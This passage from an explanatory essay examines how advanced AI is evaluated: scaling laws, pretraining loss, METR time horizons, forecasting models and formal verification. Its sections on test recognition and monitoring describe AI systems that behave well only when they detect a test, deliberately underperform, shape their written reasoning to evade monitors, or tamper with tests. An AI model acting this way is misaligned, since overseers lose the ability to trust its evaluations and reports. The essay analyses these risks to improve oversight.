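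The estimates come from simulations with four adjustable numbers, or "knobs", for physics that nobody fully understands. Designers set these to match past explosions, so the match is partly accommodation. Experiments without a nuclear explosion provide further evidence, and US officials told the Senate in May 2026 that they carry out more than a thousand a year (TASS, *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*). Each of these experiments tests only part of the process.

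Shared error matters here too. The National Academies compare two situations in which someone might call warheads "90% reliable". In one, manufacturing differences cause 10% of warheads to fail, so using two raises the chance of at least one success to 99%. In the other, the warheads are practically identical and there is a 10% chance that scientists have misjudged a property of the material, in which case every warhead fails. Using more warheads then leaves the chance of at least one success at 90%.

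In the May 2026 hearing, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the laboratories had again certified the weapons and that there was no technical need for explosive tests, although the president might order one for other reasons. The case for certifying the existing warheads is fairly strong because they are close to designs that the United States has exploded, but it gets weaker as parts age or engineers replace them. In the Academies' study, the National Research Council concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify even a new warhead without a nuclear test if it was "close" enough to tested ones, but asked them to look for ways to measure closeness. Without such a measure, the decision depends heavily on the judgement of experienced designers, and American designers who started work after 1992 have never seen a nuclear test of their own predictions.

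## Models used to evaluate advanced AI

A company that builds advanced AI has to decide whether to train its next system, release it or let it work on the company's own computers, even though that system may do things that no earlier one could. Weapons designers can at least compare an ageing warhead with earlier ones that exploded, but the AI company may have nothing comparable. People inform these decisions with formulas that predict how well a larger system will learn, tests meant to show how it will behave in use, and simulations of how fast AI will progress. Some researchers also want mathematical models of the world in which they could prove that a system is safe.

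### Scaling laws

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, starts as a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Developers call this stage *pretraining* and measure its success by the *loss*, or log-perplexity. To calculate the loss, they run the network on text it has not seen and average the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means a typical probability of 37% for the right token, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

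In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters. A common form of this *scaling law* for computing power is

L = E + k C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and k and α are fitted numbers. E is a floor that no network can get below, because some of the text is unpredictable.

A developer might run trials with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power and get final losses of 1.000, 0.897 and 0.815. The formula fits these results with E = 0.5, k = 0.5 and α = 0.1, and almost as well with E = 0.6, k = 0.4 and α = 0.135.

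| Computing power | Loss if the floor is 0.5 | Loss if the floor is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| 100 | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| 10,000 | 0.699 | 0.715 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.626 | 0.662 |

The curves still nearly match at a hundred times the computing power of the largest trial run, so the developer can forecast a run of that size fairly well without knowing the floor. The forecast for a million units is less certain.

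Scaling laws have passed tests of this kind. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. GPT-4's loss played no part in the fit, so this was prediction rather than accommodation. But the numbers in the formula come from fitting, not from a deeper theory, and the curve applies only while developers keep using the same methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that some improvements help much more in large runs than in small ones. In his invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger, so a developer who tried it only in small runs would badly underrate it.

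### The break in the trend in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published the losses of the company's systems since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own computer code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Cotra and Denain (2026), who work at METR, a research group that tests AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 systems in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

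Extrapolating the old trend at the start of 2026 would soon have given badly wrong predictions, but the break does not refute the scaling law. The law relates loss to computing power, while the trend in loss over time also depends on how much a company spends and how quickly its methods improve. If methods stay fixed, progress should slow as computing power grows steadily. In the example with a floor of 0.5, the first tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by 0.103 and the fourth by only 0.052.

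Something else must therefore have changed at OpenAI. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. OpenAI similarly gives most of the credit to long-term research and investment in computing. It gives less to the automation of research by AI, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent systems. The explanation matters for the next forecast because a backlog can run out, whereas automation might speed progress up further, and 13 points on a graph are not enough to tell the two effects apart.

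Part of the break may also come from the measurements. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. If a passage has 1,000 tokens and an average loss of 0.9 per token, its total loss is 900. Dividing the same passage into 900 tokens raises the average to 1.0, even if the network predicts the text equally well. Such a change in 2024 would have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later fall look steeper, but it could not by itself have produced the fall after February 2026.

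### Why a lower loss does not tell people what a system can do

People worry about what a system can do, and loss is only an indirect guide to that. OpenAI says its systems began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and it expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. But it admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and that it does not know what the next ones will be.

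Much of a system's ability also comes after pretraining, from *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward the system for solving problems or behaving well. This hardly affects the loss. Kaplan, who is now chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude systems, compared OpenAI's losses with scores on an index that combines many capability tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures:

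| OpenAI system | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three systems have almost the same loss but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. Open-weight systems, which anyone can download, show a similar pattern. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among open-weight systems trained to reason, capability at a fixed loss has risen about half as fast as the capability of the best of these systems.

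Loss is still useful. Within one company, when training after the pretraining stage is held roughly constant, a lower loss has usually meant a better system. A developer can trust a scaling law to check whether a large run is going to plan, but can learn little from it about what the finished system will be able to do.

### From test scores to real work

Developers therefore test the finished system. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR records how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and fits a curve to the system's success rate as the tasks get longer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every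 7 months. *METR Time Horizons* gives its later estimate for recent systems as about 3.5 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few failures to show where the model's limit lay. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) again reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities were getting harder to measure.

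A longer set of tasks would reduce that uncertainty, but the tasks would still differ from most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, few resources are limited, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. METR's *Notes* describe one result of such differences. When recent AI systems wrote code changes that passed the automatic checks in a well-known programming test, roughly half of those changes were not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept.

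OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents completed real internal research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the software that runs finished systems. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data like these that benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening.

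He is right about the level. A system with a 12-hour horizon should complete well over half of three-hour tasks, but eight months later OpenAI's agents still completed just under half. The same figures also show fast progress. In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete at a given rate had more than doubled in seven months. Test scores seem to be a better guide to the direction of change than to what work a company can safely hand over to agents.

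### Training on cases like the test

Progress on a test can also come from training that resembles the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress sped up around the time systems learned to reason at length, but one of its four measures showed no sign of a speed-up. That measure came from a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their recent training on such conditions.

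The same difficulty arises with tests of *alignment*, meaning whether a system acts as its developers and users intend. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of Claude in several ways and measured how often they misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so anyone who saw only the score would have overestimated the systems' safety. Training a system to advise people about ethical dilemmas carried over better, reducing its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero even though giving advice is quite a different task.

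This second result is more encouraging than a high score on familiar cases because the training and the test had less in common, but it is still evidence about behaviour in tests. No theory yet explains when good behaviour in one setting carries over to another, so developers have to try each kind of training and see whether it does.

### When the system can recognise a test

An AI system may behave differently when it is being tested, unlike a storm, which develops the same way whether or not anyone is scoring the forecast. METR's *Notes* summarise an experiment in which AI agents examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent systems were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or they spotted a honeypot, an opportunity to misbehave that testers had planted. OpenAI expects systems to become even better at recognising tests.

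Recognising tests can greatly lower a system's measured failure rate. Suppose a system misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, it will fail about two of 1,000, and the testers will estimate a failure rate of 0.2% instead of 2%. If its successor recognises 99%, the testers will probably see no failures in 1,000 tests. The successor looks safer although its behaviour in use has not changed, and another 10,000 tests of the same kind would not correct the estimate. The usual bound on the failure rate after a run of tests without failures doesn't apply either, since it is valid only if the tests resemble real use.

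It is hard to say how far this explains recent results. In Anthropic's automated tests, its systems with more pretraining have scored lower for misalignment, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. The larger systems may really behave better, but Kaplan cautions that they are also more aware of being tested, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that such assessments are less reliable than developers claim, partly because a system might deliberately underperform without anyone noticing. In exercises, auditors have often detected systems that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, but Redwood Research notes that one recent exercise failed, and that nobody knows how well these successes carry over to systems that misbehave for other reasons.

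Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. Misbehaviour in a test shows that the system is capable of it, and the result is more relevant to real use if the system did not recognise the test. A company can therefore reasonably stop a release because of a failed test and still not treat a passed test as proof of safety.

Evaluating AI differs from weather forecasting in two further ways. First, the atmosphere keeps following the same physics, so old forecasts remain relevant even when ECMWF revises its model. AI companies replace the systems whose behavior they are trying to predict, and a record of how one system behaved may be of little use in predicting the next. The 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. Second, weather forecasters can observe severe storms, but nobody can let an AI system seize control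 of a power grid to find out how often it would try. A company that waited for such a case before correcting its estimate might correct it too late.

### Simulating the path to automated research

Forecasters also want to know when AI systems will be able to do AI research without people, because progress might then become very fast. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which this happens during 2027. One of the simulations behind it extrapolated METR's time horizons until they reached a length the forecasters thought sufficient for a superhuman programmer. It repeated the calculation many times with different parameter values to produce a range of dates.

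The form of the curve has a strong effect on the result. Take a horizon that stands at 12 hours today and has to reach 2,000 hours, about a year of work. This requires 7.4 doublings. If each doubling takes 4 months, the total is 30 months. If the first takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, as in one version of the *AI 2027* model, the total for n doublings is

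4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

which gives 22 months. As n increases, this total approaches 40 months but never exceeds it, so on this assumption every horizon, however long, lies less than 40 months away.

| Time for each doubling | From 12 to 2,000 hours | From 12 to 6,000 hours | From 43 seconds to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 7 months | 52 months | 63 months | 121 months |
| Always 4 months | 30 months | 36 months | 69 months |
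| 4 months at first, then 10% less each time | 22 months | 24 months | 34 months |

The last column shows that if today's systems were a thousand times less capable, the date would move by more than three years with steady four-month doublings, but, oddly, by only one year with shrinking ones. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous physicist titotal, criticizes this insensitivity and argues that the forecasters gave little justification for the shape of the curve. Progress should accelerate if AI speeds up AI research, but we cannot tell from past horizons how strongly, and a small annual error in the estimated acceleration becomes a large error in the date.

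The AI Futures Project has since replaced the model with a more detailed one, the AI Futures Model, in which automation feeds back into the pace of research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged its weaknesses in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*: nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would be enough to replace human programmers, and people who disagree about the shape of the curve get vastly different predictions. They added other ways to calibrate the model, including by how much AI already speeds up programmers and how much revenue it earns.

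Even modest changes have moved the forecasts a long way. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated programmer moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 within three months. Among other changes, he had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and reduced the horizon required from three years of work to one. In February, METR's Thomas Kwa built a simpler version of the AI Futures Model, with only eight parameters, which put the automation of 99% of AI research at around 2032. The two milestones differ, but the choice of model clearly affects the forecast too.

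### A forecast that gave the outcome less than a 4% chance

The AI Futures Model has had one conspicuous test. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and in November 2026 METR estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that most of the speed-up came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an acceleration by November.

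One surprise should reduce confidence in a model but does not refute it, since events with a 4% chance do happen. If a rival model had given the same outcome a 20% chance, the odds would shift by at least five to one in the rival's favour. The forecasters have since changed their forecast, and all now expect AI systems that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

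One of their new forecasts keeps the old model and discards every simulated future that does not match the 1.7-fold acceleration. The remaining runs have a median date of February 2027. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moved later again, because the rise from May to November was then slower than in most of the other runs. Discarding runs is a form of tuning, so the match with November is not evidence for the model. It also leaves the model's equations unchanged. If they were wrong in August, the few runs that reached the right value in November may have done so for the wrong reason.

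Other methods gave different dates. Extrapolating the recent improvement in *research taste*, the ability to choose which ideas are worth testing, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating from AI researchers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. These methods share much of their evidence, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it seems.

The evidence is hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report on the grounds that the data would help competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public systems could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The acceleration is clear only when the data include systems the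 company had not released.

A defender of these simulations can fairly answer that people will form expectations about AI progress anyway, and that an explicit model can at least be shown to be wrong. The August model's prediction was precise enough to fail within three months, while most opinions about AI are less precise. A government can also use the simulations to see which assumptions lead to early dates, and prepare for several of them. thezvi recommends something like this in *Quickly, There's No Time*, arguing that a plan should work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. But the simulations cannot yet support a choice between, say, early 2027 and mid 2028.

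### Proofs inside a model of the world

Since the worst failures cannot be sampled, some researchers would rather rule them out by proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
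- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, or a proven limit on the probability of harm, that other people can check.

For a delivery drone, the world model might contain the equations of flight and allow for any gust of up to 15 m/s, and the specification might require the drone to stay at least 10 m from people. A proof would have an advantage over testing because it would cover every combination of gusts within that limit, including those that no test flight has met, and would hold even if the software could recognise a test. Engineers have used similar methods to prove important properties of a few compilers and small operating systems, but nobody has done so for advanced AI acting in the world at large.

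The proof applies to the real drone only to the extent that the world model is accurate. Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology do not provide anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules for the real world. Even if they did, he argued, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He thought that the AI threats people fear most, such as engineered diseases, involve systems far too complex to model this way.

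Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple and Skalse's co-authors, replied that known physics covers the conditions people live in, and that engineers routinely work with models that are good enough. A world model can give safe limits without predicting everything, just as a bridge designer assumes a heavier load than the bridge will ever carry.

Omohundro's reply works for bridges because engineers choose materials and shapes whose behavior is easy to calculate, and have tested them for a long time. It could also work for a lock that opens only for a valid digital key, or a chip that stops working without regular permission. It helps little in predicting whether a new protein will harm people, or how a voter will react to a persuasive message. The laws of physics hold in those cases too but, as with turbulence, nobody can derive the answer from them. Safe limits don't help much either if they have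 to be so wide that almost every useful action counts as possibly harmful.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues allow for world models learned from data. This would extend the method to more subjects, but people would have to trust the learned model because of its track record, and extrapolation would again be the weak point. An AI system could make matters worse by searching for plans that the model rates as safe, because that search can favour plans the model is wrong about. ECMWF's cloud formula doesn't have this problem, since its errors don't affect what the weather does. Suppose the model is wrong about 10 of 1,000 possible plans, and rates those 10 highest because it omits their harmful effects. A plan chosen at random has a 1% chance of being one of them, but a system that picks the highest-rated plan will pick one every time.

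### What partial understanding adds

*Interpretability* research also goes beyond test results by studying what the numbers inside a neural network represent and how they produce its output. A complete account would come close to the theory this field lacks, and it might show whether a system behaved well in a test because it had the right goals or because it detected that it was being tested.

Researchers are not close to a complete account of how a neural network works. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team would shift from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Complete explanations had proved difficult. Translating a network's internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic already used tools that do this as a basis for monitoring its systems in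 use. Lindsey wrote that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Partial understanding can still help, as it did when climate scientists traced CESM2's unstable ice age simulation to its cloud formulas. If a monitor showed that an AI system was treating a situation as a test, evaluators would have evidence that more test results could not provide, and would know to discount the system's good behaviour there.

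A monitor that turns an AI system's internal activity into text is a learned model, so people need a record of when it is right. They can build one by planting a known thought or goal in a system and checking whether the monitor reports it. The results may not hold for goals that nobody planted, or for a stronger system that represents goals differently.

Developers also read the reasoning that systems write down before they answer. This reasoning is easier to read than the systems' internal activity, but the systems may be able to influence it. METR found that a small amount of extra training raised the average rate at which four systems could control their written reasoning on request from 2.9% to 8.8% on unfamiliar tasks. Kaplan accepts that systems with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. He still expects monitors to catch specific kinds of misconduct,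 such as tampering with a test, if developers make the monitors more capable along with the systems they watch. That is plausible for misconduct that leaves traces in a system's actions, but less plausible for a bad intention that the system has not yet acted on.

### Whether to set limits by these models

OpenAI published its losses partly to propose that companies agree on a pretraining loss that none of them would go below until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pretraining loss is a single number that developers have measured for years, and using it does not require guessing which dangerous ability will come next. It might also work across companies. Microsoft has measured one of its systems on OpenAI's data and obtained 0.819, though only because OpenAI gave it access and both use the same tokens.

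Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. In Parker's terms, loss is adequate for research but doubtful for setting limits. A limit of 0.89, for instance, would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted the more capable o3. Companies under such a limit would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which can teach a system to pursue high scores instead of what its developers wanted. They might also find ways to keep the measured loss high without weakening the system. The limit would then change the relation between loss and ability that it depended on, much as a government that exploited the Phillips curve changed the relation between inflation and unemployment. Ivanov estimates that a limit on loss could at best halve the speed of progress, if the results for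 open-weight systems carry over.

Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including tests of ability after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a system can evade monitoring, and figures on how much AI speeds up research. The combination is harder to game than one number, but a system might recognise most of its parts as tests. He also suggests that outside auditors work inside the companies, and that each company wait before using a new system internally to develop the next one. These two suggestions depend less on any forecast being right. A delay gives people a chance to notice mistakes that their models did not predict, provided the system's behaviour during that time reveals them.
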